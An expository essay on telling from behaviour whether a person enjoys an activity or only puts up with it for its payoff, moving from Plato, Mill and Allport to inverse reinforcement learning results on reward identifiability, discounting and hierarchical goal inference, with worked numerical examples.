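# Telling drudgery from enjoyment: inferring from behavior whether a person values an activity or only its payoff

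## What it means to put up with an activity rather than value it

People do some things because they like doing them and other things because of what comes afterwards. The difference matters when a friend, a researcher or a computer program tries to infer what a person wants from their behavior, but it is easy to miss because both motives can produce exactly the same behavior.

Suppose a reluctant bookkeeper and a keen one each spend an hour every evening on bookkeeping. If an hour of nothing in particular is worth 0, the reluctant bookkeeper, who dislikes the work, values the hour at −2 and the finished accounts at 5. The keen bookkeeper enjoys the work and values the hour at +2, but hardly anybody needs the accounts, so they are worth only 1. The total is 3 for both, so both do the work every evening and their diaries look the same.

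The arithmetic has a general form. Write $a$ for the activity value, meaning what doing the activity is worth to the person in itself, and $p$ for the later payoff, the result it leads to. The total is then

$$V = a + \delta p$$

where $\delta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting means giving a payoff less weight the longer the person has to wait for it. If the reluctant bookkeeper's accounts will be worth 10 when the tax bill arrives and the discount factor is 0.5, they count for 5 this evening. The 5 and the 1 in the example are figures after discounting. (People with present bias, who give extra weight to whatever falls now, need a more complicated rule.)

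A person has an intrinsic preference for an activity if they want to do it for itself and would choose it even if nothing further came of it. The keen bookkeeper has one, because +2 remains without the payoff. An instrumental activity is one that a person does for something it leads to, and it may be unpleasant, neutral or enjoyed. Drudgery is an instrumental activity that the person would rather not do but puts up with for its payoff, so $a$ is below zero and $\delta p$ is large enough to outweigh it.

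Whether an activity is instrumental depends on what the person thinks it leads to. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, treat an action as an instrument only relative to an agent and a purpose, and they judge the connection between action and purpose by what the agent believes rather than by what the action physically causes. Someone who swallows a bitter, useless tonic every morning for her health is therefore acting instrumentally. An observer who knows the tonic is useless, but forgets that she doesn't, might conclude that she likes the taste.

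### Means, ends and activities that are both

The distinction goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. In book II, Glaucon sorts goods into three classes. People welcome the first, such as joy and harmless pleasures, for their own sake. They love the second, such as understanding, sight and health, both for themselves and for their consequences. The third includes exercise, medical treatment and money-making, which are "laborious and painful yet beneficial" and which nobody would accept without the rewards.

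As Glaucon describes them, exercise, medicine and money-making are drudgery in the sense just defined. His scheme has no place for useful things that are neither pleasant nor painful, such as locking the front door. It also classifies activities without considering who is doing them, though the right class depends on both. Many people run for pleasure, and some bookkeepers are keen on work that others do reluctantly.

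Glaucon then asks Socrates which class justice belongs in. Socrates says that a happy person loves it both for itself and for its results. Glaucon answers that most people think of it as toil that one practices for rewards and reputation. He doesn't believe this himself, but he argues for it because he wants to hear Socrates praise justice for its own sake. Socrates and the majority disagree even though both can watch the same just acts. Glaucon points out that as long as a just man receives honors and gifts, nobody can be sure whether he is just for justice's sake or for the gifts. So he proposes imagining the just man without these rewards, and then with a reputation for the worst injustice, for which he is whipped and racked.

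Glaucon's ordeal is a harsher test than the question requires. Setting the payoff to zero is enough to show whether the activity value is positive or negative. If the payoff falls to −5, even the keen bookkeeper, who does like the work, quits because her total is −3. The ordeal measures how strong a preference is, so a person can have the preference and still fail.

Some modern definitions assume that a person who does something as a means doesn't enjoy it. In *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019) follow the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci in describing extrinsic motivation as doing something because it leads to a separable outcome. They add that the person feels spurred on by the reward despite not enjoying the task. Their example is Jacek, who finds training for a marathon a huge effort and forces himself through it. This added condition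 leaves out a runner who loves the training and also wants the medal, though Maslen and colleagues say that a mixture of both motives often sustains long projects.

They compare Jacek with Maurice, who dislikes exercise just as much but takes a drug that makes each session less of a burden. Maurice trains more often and for longer, and finishes the marathon in the same time. The drug has changed only how burdensome he finds the training. An observer who counted training hours would probably conclude, without grounds, that Maurice cares more about running than Jacek does.

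Motives mix most thoroughly in paid work. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, the psychologists Schwartz and Wrzesniewski describe a second-grade teacher who enjoys her days with the children, takes satisfaction in teaching well, and also likes the respect, the salary and the summers off. These are all consequences of her work, but they need not all be her reasons for doing it. To find out which are, one would have to ask whether she would stay if the salary disappeared, or leave if another occupation offered the same salary. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski also criticize researchers' common inference that if a reward changes someone's behavior, the person was acting for the reward all along. If the keen bookkeeper's payoff doubled, she may well work another half hour, even though she already enjoyed the work and still does.

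Schwartz and Wrzesniewski also argue against using pleasure as the mark of a valued activity. Most medical students do not enjoy learning anatomy, and most competitive athletes do not enjoy weight training, yet both belong to pursuits that they care about for more than the pay. This is a good reason to read "activity value" broadly, as worth to the person and not just moment-to-moment fun. Whether a person values an activity also depends on the period in question. A swimmer who loves her sport but dreads the weight room values swimming over the whole season, but only puts up with it on a morning of weight training.

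### How a means becomes an end, and how habit differs

How much a person values an activity also changes over time, sometimes because of the payoff. John Stuart Mill gave the example of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that its worth lies in what it buys. Yet people come to want it for itself, and their desire to possess it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, objected that this contradicts Mill's doctrine that people desire only pleasure. The objection is serious for Mill's ethics, but it doesn't refute his observation about how people come to want money.

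In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned the same observation into a general theory that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. He describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a student who took a course because it met at a convenient hour and became absorbed in the subject for life. His most pointed example is a young mother, dismayed at the drudgery ahead, who tends her child out of fear of the neighbors and the law until "her burden becomes a joy". Someone who knew only why she began would misjudge why she continues.

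Most of these examples are everyday stories in which the original motive is assumed. They make it plausible that means turn into ends, but they don't show how often this happens.

William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives back to instincts, objected to theories of this kind. If practice turns a means into a motive, he argued, then walking, speaking and dressing, which people practice most, ought to be overwhelming passions. Allport replied that only unfinished skills drive people. A novice driver is eager to drive, but once she has mastered the skill, she drives to get somewhere. Art and science keep attracting people because nobody finishes them. He conceded a few exceptions, such as people who like going for walks. If he is right, the keen bookkeeper may be keen because she is still learning, and in ten years she may value an hour of bookkeeping only for the accounts it produces.

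A person may spend many hours on an activity because they like it, because they want its result, or out of habit. A habit is behavior that a familiar situation sets off, and it can continue when the person wants neither the activity nor its result. Mill wrote that people continue from habit many things they began from some motive, sometimes noticing only after they have acted, and sometimes against their own deliberate preference.

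A bookkeeper whose shop closed last spring might still sit down at her desk after supper, open the ledger, and fill a page before she remembers that nobody needs the figures. The hour is worth −1 to her and the payoff is zero, so she wouldn't do the work if she were choosing by the sum of the two. But she is acting out of habit and isn't really choosing. An observer who assumes that she is choosing can't tell her from the keen bookkeeper, who also carries on without a payoff.

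Allport's own evidence does not always separate habit from liking. He reports that factory workers who had sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after the incentives ended, and he lists this beside the student who fell in love with a subject. But he also calls it a "habit of working at a faster tempo", and the finding gives no evidence that the workers had come to like working fast. His better cases include a sign that habit alone would not obviously produce. The musician, for example, longs for the instrument during an enforced absence, away from the room and the hour that would trigger a habit. Separating habit from liking more firmly requires experiments that change the payoff or the situation.

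### Whether someone else could do it

We can't tell from how a person feels about a task whether somebody else could take it over. The standard test comes from Margaret Reid, an American economist who wanted to count the unpaid work that national income figures leave out, and so had to distinguish production at home from consumption. In *Household Production and the Household Economy*, Ironmonger quotes her 1934 book, which counts an activity as productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker", as cooking a meal can be but eating it can't.

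Statisticians still use the idea. According to the history article *A critique of approaches to ‘domestic work’*, the United Nations' 1993 rules for national accounts take their definition of productive activity from Reid. Under those rules, washing, preparing meals and caring for children count as productive, while sleeping and exercising do not, because nobody can have another person do them on their behalf. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis asks whether someone would pay an outsider to do the job, as many parents do for child care but nobody does for watching television.

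Ironmonger sees a flaw in Reid's test because it classes learning as unproductive, since paying someone to take your piano lessons won't teach you the piano. That may be a flaw when measuring an economy, but it is the right answer when deciding whether to help somebody. In *Home Production* (2005), the US National Research Council likewise says that laundry passes the test, while studying and exercise fail it even though they may be critical to building skill and health. Whether an activity passes is independent of whether the person enjoys it. The council notes that a woman who repairs her own roof may enjoy the creative side of the job, and that this doesn't change how the work should count.

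A task is delegable if the person still receives its payoff when someone else does it. This definition differs slightly from Reid's test, which refers to paid workers. *The First World/Third Party Criterion* (Wood, 1997) criticizes that test for measuring unpaid work against a market standard. An observer who wants to help does not need that standard, because a neighbor or a machine can do the laundry even if the town has no laundry service.

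Suppose some everyday tasks have the same values as the two bookkeepers' hours, help costs nothing, and the freed hour is worth zero.

| Task | Activity value | Discounted payoff | Total if the person does it | Total if someone else does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry, disliked | −2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Laundry, enjoyed | +2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Physiotherapy exercises, disliked | −2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Piano practice, enjoyed | +2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

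Help with the laundry makes a person who dislikes the chore better off by 2 and a person who enjoys it worse off by 2. Physiotherapy is as unpleasant as the disliked laundry, but the patient's knee gets stronger only if the patient bends it, so the exercises lose all their value if someone else does them. Someone else can still help by booking the appointment and driving. Piano practice can't be handed over either, even if the child hates every scale.

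Whether someone can delegate a task can depend on what they want from it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis lists gardening as household production, which is correct for someone who only wants a tidy lawn. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski's devoted gardener wants a beautiful garden but will not hire anyone to produce it, because part of what she wants is to have grown it herself, and she would lose that even if the finished garden were identical.

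### Three mistakes

An observer who confuses these questions can make three mistakes. One is to conclude that a person enjoys work she only puts up with. Someone who sees the reluctant bookkeeper at her desk every night may decide that she loves accounts and give her more of them to do. Each extra hour leaves her worse off by 2, and if the new accounts have no payoff for her, nothing makes up for that loss.

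Another error is mistaking an activity someone enjoys for a chore. Bookkeeping has a reputation as a chore, so a well-meaning helper might automate it for a person who enjoys it. She still gets her accounts, but she loses most of what made her evening worthwhile. This error may be harder to notice than the opposite one, since the task is finished and the helper can point to the time saved.

The last mistake is taking over unpleasant work that benefits a person only if they do it themselves. This is easy to see with exercises such as knee bends. It is easier to miss with homework, which many people, and now AI assistants, will do for a student, because the finished page can look the same as one the student struggled through. The helper may be right that the student hates the work and is grateful to be rid of it, but wrong about the payoff, which is what the student learns by doing it.

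## What a record of choices can and cannot prove

The two bookkeepers' diaries looked the same, but each recorded only one kind of choice. A longer record, or a cleverer analysis of it, might separate the person who likes the work from the person who only wants the accounts. Computer scientists study this kind of inference under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each step a number for how good it is, and a program works out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and infers the reward function that would explain them. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

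### From actions to values

For example, a student might sign up for two lessons and an exam, with the option to quit before any of them. The observer first lists the states the student can be in (not started, one lesson done, two lessons done, finished), the actions available in each state (continue or quit), and where each action leads.

The observer then proposes a reward function in which each lesson is worth −1 to the student, the exam is worth +5 and quitting is worth 0. Ignoring discounting for now, continuing is worth 5 just before the exam, −1 + 5 = 4 before the second lesson, and −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 before the first. Quitting is worth 0 at each point, so a student with these values does best to finish the course.

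People do not always take the better option. If the observer assumed that they did, a single lapse would rule out the true reward function. Most researchers therefore assume noisy choice, in which a better option is more likely but never certain. In the usual version, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{kQ(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{kQ(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total worth of taking the action and choosing well afterwards, and $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, only the difference between them matters. If $k$ is 1, differences of 3, 4 and 5 give probabilities of about 95%, 98% and 99%, so the student has a 93% chance of completing all three steps.

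Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a judgment about her values. The observer multiplies how plausible each reward function seemed beforehand by how probable it makes the observed actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Suppose the only rival is a reward function under which the student cares about nothing and decides each step by a coin flip. She would then have a 12.5% chance of completing the course. If the two reward functions seemed equally plausible beforehand, her finishing the course raises the probability of the first from 50% to 88%, so the method works well in this case.

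### Moving the reward along a plan

A third candidate is a student who enjoys every lesson and the exam, each worth +1 to her. She also hates dropping out, and hates it more the further she has got. Quitting is worth 0 to her at the start, −2 after the first lesson and −4 after the second.

| Next step | Wants the exam: continue | Wants the exam: quit | Enjoys every step: continue | Enjoys every step: quit | Difference for both |
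|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lesson | −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second lesson | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Exam | 5 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 5 |

The differences match at every point, so both students continue and quit with exactly the same probabilities, even though one finds the lessons drudgery and the other enjoys them. If the observer found the two students equally plausible before seeing any data, she will still find them equally plausible after watching ten thousand courses.

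Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule behind this example. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with 0 for the finished state. Then change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \delta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step's reward gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The potential added at one step of a plan is subtracted at the next, so the total values of all the options in a given state shift by the same amount and the best option stays best. In the example, $\delta$ is 1 and the potentials are 0, 2, 4 and 0. The first lesson becomes −1 + 2 − 0 = +1, the second −1 + 4 − 2 = +1, and the exam 5 + 0 − 4 = +1. If the potentials were 0, 1, 2 and 0 instead, both lessons would be worth 0. The same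 record therefore fits a student who dislikes the lessons, one who is indifferent to them and one who enjoys them.

Ng and his coauthors were instead trying to help programmers design rewards. Programmers often speed up a learning program by adding small rewards along the way, for instance for reaching a subgoal, but some of these added rewards had made programs learn the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that added rewards built from potentials leave the best behavior unchanged, and that any other added reward can change it unless one assumes more about the environment. An observer trying to recover the rewards from the best behavior therefore cannot tell whether rewards built from potentials were added.

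An observer could settle the student's case by assuming that quitting is worth 0 whenever she does it. The potentials after the first and second lessons must then both be 0, which leaves −1, −1 and +5 as the only possible values. But this assumption is about how she would feel after dropping out, and she never dropped out, so the observer has to get it from somewhere other than the record.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains when the observer has unlimited data. When choices are noisy, the observer can't tell whether potentials have been added to the reward, or whether reward has been moved between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose two students each pass an exam half the time. One wants the certificate and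 values a pass at 10 and a fail at 0, so the exam is worth 5 to her on average. The other likes sitting exams and values this one at 5 whatever the result, so she makes the same choices as the first.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. Either reward function is good enough to predict whether the student will finish the same course next year, or to build a robot that behaves as she does in that course. But an observer who is considering sparing her the lessons needs to know which one is right.

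### Ninety-nine boring days

In the exam example the two explanations fit the data equally well, but in practice the wrong one can fit better. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program based on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A program that models her goal could be right every day, but small errors in how it models her pursuit of that goal may bring its accuracy below 99%.

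An illustrative calculation shows how large those errors have to be. Statisticians often grade forecasts by log score, here a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose the "enjoys it" model gives 99% to working every day. Its penalty is about 0.01 on each of the 99 working days and 4.6 on day 100, when she stops to collect her reward, for a total of 5.6. The true model, which predicts 99 days of work and then collecting the reward, has no penalty if it gives each day's action a probability of 100%. But if it gives the right action only 90% each day, because it can't predict exactly when she rests or how she divides the work, its total penalty is 10.5. It scores worse than the false model whenever that daily probability is below about 94.5%.

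The true model needs higher daily confidence when the plan is longer. If the goal comes on day 1,000, the same arithmetic requires about 98.5%, because the one revealing day counts for less among so many ordinary ones.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a real person's work contains more clues than this. A student who cares only about the exam might skip the chapters that are not on it, and a model that accounted for the exam would predict this. They grant that the objection is reasonable but point to a precedent in language modeling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models built on trees to predict the next word better than models that treated a sentence as a string of words. Instead, the simpler models predicted better. The precedent shows that a truer theory doesn't automatically predict better, though it doesn't show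 that models of human goals will fail in the same way.

The "enjoys it" model fails when a shortcut to the goal appears. Suppose that on day 50 somebody offers the person a way to reach the goal at once. The model still assigns a 99% probability to her doing another day of boring work, but she takes the shortcut. An assistant that relied on the model might never have offered her the shortcut, and then no failed prediction would have exposed the mistake.

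What an observer can infer also depends on whether they follow one person or see many people briefly. Steinhardt and Evans compare panel data, which track the same people over time, with repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. In their example, a candidate's support rises by 2 points in the polls after a speech. The polls would look the same whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% switched to her while 4% left.

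Plans raise the same problem. Suppose 50 of a library's 100 members study there each evening. They may be the same 50 people, who love to read, or all 100 members may be taking turns as their exams come up. Following one member for a year would show whether she stops coming the day after her exam. Websites do follow individuals for years, but only online. Steinhardt and Evans note that a site may log every evening a student spends with her course notes but miss the final exam and the internship that her grade earns her. Because such a record includes much of her work and little of its payoff, it makes drudgery look like enjoyment.

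### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

So far the observer has known how the student's wants turn into actions. Mistakes about this are called misspecification, and they can be ordinary. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. A program that cannot represent forgetting might conclude that someone who keeps forgetting his passwords likes to reset them. An observer who decides that the woman with the useless tonic likes its taste makes the same mistake.

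No model will be free of such mistakes. Skalse's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The practical question is whether the values inferred from a mostly accurate model will be mostly accurate too.

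*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares how well the standard models for inferring values from behavior tolerate wrong assumptions. The model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. The noisy-choice model tolerates a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are. If the noise follows a different pattern than the model assumes, it still identifies the best course of action, provided the person takes the best action more often than any other. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about the discount factor or about where actions lead. Even when a model contains no mistake, it cannot guarantee that values learned in one setting will identify the best action in another.

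These results concerned exact agreement. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They proved that an error in the discount factor, however small, removes any guarantee that this difference will stay below 0.5, which is about the difference between two unrelated reward functions. The same holds for errors about where actions lead. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct conclusions.

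They explain the result with a three-state world, which translates easily into lessons and exams. Suppose the exam always follows the lesson, staying home is worth 0, and the student's discount factor is 0.90 per step. If the lesson is worth −1 and the exam 5, attending is worth −1 + 0.90 × 5 = 3.5. For a second student, the lesson is worth 899 and the exam −995. Attending is also worth 899 − 0.90 × 995 = 3.5 to her, so both students behave identically. At a discount factor of 0.91, though, the first student should still attend, while the second would be better off at home by about 6. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 draws the same conclusion about both students, so she must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

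Nobody has values like the second student's, which limits what the theorem implies for real people. It is a worst-case result, so a single bizarre counterexample is enough to prove it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, as long as the true one is not among them. In the one example their 2023 paper gives, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only a single step in the whole plan carries any reward. But that assumption cannot help an observer who wants to know whether the lessons are pleasant, because it already sets their reward to zero.

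### Patience and pleasure

At ordinary values, the discount factor causes a milder but more relevant error. For the student whose differences between continuing and quitting are 3, 4 and 5, an observer who assumes that quitting is always worth 0 will infer that the exam is worth 5. The second lesson plus the discounted exam must total 4, so the second lesson is worth $4 - 5\delta$. By the same reasoning, the first lesson is worth $3 - 4\delta$. Both lessons are therefore worth −1 with no discounting, but with a discount factor of 0.5 the first is worth +1 and the second +1.5.

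So the same record fits a patient student who puts up with the lessons and an impatient one who enjoys them. Both lessons are drudgery if $\delta$ is above 0.8, and both are enjoyable if it is below 0.75. A $\delta$ that low is implausible if the lessons are a week apart, because the student would give next year's payoffs practically no weight. It is more plausible if each step is a year of a degree course.

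*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces a general version of this result to the economists John Rust in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, who showed that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs. Most applied work has assumed a value for the discount factor. That may be reasonable in a study of when firms replace machinery, but if the question is whether somebody likes her work, the assumed value can determine the answer.

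The economists' main remedy is to find something that changes what a person expects later without changing what she experiences now. Suppose the college offers a scholarship to everyone who sits the exam. Her difference at the exam rises by 2, and her difference at the second lesson rises by 1.8. The lesson itself hasn't changed, so the discount factor must be 1.8/2 = 0.9. With that factor, the lessons are worth −0.6 and −0.5, which means she dislikes them.

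Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that such a change narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single one. Suppose that attending the first lesson now brings a gift worth 10 one step later and a bill for 10 one step after that, whatever the student does next. The value of attending rises by $10\delta - 10\delta^2$. If the observer sees a rise of 0.9, the discount factor could be 0.9 or 0.1. The student dislikes both lessons if it is 0.9 but enjoys them if it is 0.1.

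People with present bias have two unknown discount factors instead of one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that the observer then needs at least two such restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* instead proposes using assumptions about the shape of the payoff function, such as that a payoff never falls as some quantity rises. Studies with real data usually mix several assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, warns that it is often unclear how much of an estimate comes from the change in later payoffs and how much from the formula the researchers chose for the payoffs.

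Present bias also breaks the link between values and behavior, because it can make people abandon unpleasant work they had judged worthwhile. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home.

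Three people with exactly these values can leave three different records. One sticks to her original plan, buys the membership and exercises. Another does not foresee her change of mind, so she buys the membership and goes home. The third foresees it and never buys. An observer who took each to be consistent over time might conclude that only the first cares about fitness, though all three want the benefits equally and dislike the exercise equally. (A similar error arises with people who put off a task until its deadline.)

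Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, an observer cannot infer a person's values from her choices precisely enough to work out what she should do if she discounted consistently. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data and knows which of these three kinds of person she is and exactly how she discounts. The result matters to a helper who wants to serve someone's long-term plans rather than her momentary impulses.

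### Wants or irrationality

In all these cases, the observer assumes that the person is trying, more or less competently, to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions, biases included. The observer sees only the actions that the two produce together. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward function fits the record, because some planner would turn it into the same behavior.

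Three extreme pairs of reward and planner fit the same behavior equally well. Suppose a bookkeeper works every evening. In the first pair, she wants nothing, and her planner produces bookkeeping regardless. In the second, the reward is for exactly the action she takes at each moment, and her planner selects the most rewarding action available. In the third, she hates exactly what she does, and her planner always selects the worst option. The first two are pure forms of habit and enjoyment. The third is absurd, but no record of her actions contradicts it.

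Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual way of choosing among theories that fit, preferring the simplest, doesn't help here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by that measure the extreme pairs are among the simplest. A realistic description of a person is much longer because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number, like the last digits of her social security number, sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less for wine. Any realistic description also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which all the wants are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of those reversed wants.

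One part of the argument, that realistic descriptions are long, is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true description is the shortest. They reply that such a language would have to be contrived. It is hard to see how someone could design it without already knowing which description is true.

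People nevertheless judge one another's wants every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and see the task ahead as finding the smallest set that is enough to infer what people want. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt a friend who judges that the bookkeeper is tired of her ledgers, but more reason to doubt that a program with no built-in assumptions about people could learn what they want just by watching enough of them.

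### How far varied circumstances help

The natural way to resolve the ambiguity is to watch the same person in different circumstances. This works very well for the student, whose ten thousand completed courses did not help separate the two explanations. Suppose she can sit the exam without taking the lessons, and the exam is worth the same to her either way. A student who only wants the exam gets 5 by skipping the lessons and 3 by attending them, while one who enjoys every step gets 1 by skipping and 3 by attending. With the same noisy choice as before, the first skips with a probability of 88% and the second with a probability of 12%. A single decision to skip therefore multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by about seven, and two decisions multiply them by about 55.

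Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that the ambiguity over where reward falls along a plan disappears if the observer sees a perfectly rational person act in every possible kind of environment. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers have reduced the ambiguity by combining behavior from several tasks. Nobody can watch a person in every possible environment, but a helper doesn't need a complete reward function. To decide whether to take over the bookkeeping, it may be enough to see whether the bookkeeper still does the work when the finished accounts are available without it.

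The inference still assumes that the person's values stay the same while her circumstances change. Allport's sailor and young mother give reason to doubt this over a period of years. It also assumes that the change affects only what the observer thinks it affects. For example, a student might skip the lessons because she dislikes the new teacher. Experimenters can address some of these problems by deliberately changing the payoffs and drawbacks themselves.

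Observing a person in varied circumstances helps less with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in many imagined situations. Yet most people who know something about addiction would hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. More situations like these would only add correct predictions to a theory that may be wrong about what he wants.

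Some choices may deserve more weight than others. Steinhardt and Evans report a suggestion by several authors that people's decisions reflect their values better when they have taken time over them, asked for advice or tried out the alternatives. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but many people would accept it, and it gives an observer something definite to look for. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning it into a workable and safe algorithm remains difficult. The bookkeeper whose shop has closed might remember, a page into the ledger, that nobody needs the figures. Whether she then stops or carries on is better evidence of what she wants than the page she has just filled.

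## Programs that infer plans and subgoals

The program that wrongly inferred that 99 boring days were enjoyable treated each day as a separate choice. It would have done better by treating them as parts of one plan. Researchers have been building programs for hierarchical goal inference for more than a decade. These programs infer a person's larger goal together with the smaller steps and routines that serve it.

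### Planning in chunks

People rarely weigh every action separately. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and the bus, and doesn't compare every path she could take. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this saves effort but can make people overlook better choices. In their example, a traveler takes a taxi because taxis have served her well before, and she never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumes she considered every option could conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

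Computer scientists call such a chunk an option. It has a start condition (the situations in which a person can begin it), a way of acting while it lasts, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each situation. For "take a taxi", the start condition might be standing on a busy street with money, the way of acting is hailing a cab and giving the address, and the stopping rule is getting out on arrival. A single action, such as one step north, counts as an option that stops right after that action.

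An option is a routine, but it differs from a habit because a person chooses it for its expected result. A traveler picks a taxi because she expects it to get her across town, even though she doesn't reconsider the choice at every corner.

### The taxi driver's detour

Cundy and Filan tested their algorithm on a simulated taxi driver in a town of 25 squares with four landmarks. The driver gets a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger, and penalties of 1 for each move and 10 for a failed attempt to pick someone up or drop someone off. Entering up to five of the squares carries no penalty, and the observer has to work out which ones, choosing among about 6.7 million possible reward functions.

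The driver works one square east of a landmark and knows the way to work by heart. When a passenger wants to go to the landmark, the driver goes to his workplace and then one square west, even if there is a shorter way. A flat model, one without routines, can explain this detour only by noise or by something attractive about the squares along it.

The algorithm starts by listing every sequence of routines and single moves that could have produced the recorded actions. For each candidate reward function, it then calculates how likely a noisy planner would be to choose each sequence, using the same noisy-choice rule as before but applying it to routines as well as single moves. Finally, it adds up these probabilities and applies Bayes' rule:

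$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \sum_h P(\text{record} \mid h)\,P(h \mid R)$$

Here $h$ is one possible sequence, $P(h \mid R)$ is the chance that the driver would choose it, and $P(\text{record} \mid h)$ is the chance that it would produce exactly the recorded moves.

A made-up trip shows why the sum matters. Suppose the driver makes five moves to his workplace and then one move west. He may have started the "go to work" routine at once, started it after one, two, three or four separate moves, or chosen all six moves separately, so there are six sequences to add up. Suppose also that with no favorite road, he has a 40% chance of starting the routine at each square before the workplace and a 30% chance of making the observed move separately. If he enjoys the road to work, these chances are 50% and 40%. The last move has a 50% chance in either case. In a model without the routine, the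 remaining probabilities scale up, so each of the first five moves has a 50% chance if he has no favorite road and an 80% chance if he enjoys the road to work.

| The driver's taste | Probability of the trip without routines | Probability of the trip with the routine |
|---|---|---|
| No favorite road | 1.6% | 29% |
| Enjoys the road to work | 16% | 42% |

In the flat model, which has no routines, one trip multiplies the odds that he enjoys the road by about ten, compared with 1.5 in the model with the routine. After five such trips, the odds have grown by a factor of more than 100,000 in the flat model and less than seven in the other.

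Cundy and Filan saw the same pattern. As they added trips, the probability that the flat model gave the true reward function fell closer and closer to zero. They then made the task harder by leaving the driver's routines out of their program's input. The program assumed only that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the flat model gave it less than 0.03.

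So the program avoids one false sign of enjoyment, but it doesn't measure how the driver feels about driving. Cundy and Filan say that a square with no penalty might represent light traffic or a road he enjoys, and the algorithm can't distinguish these because both just lower the penalty for crossing the square. They set the penalty for every other square at 1.

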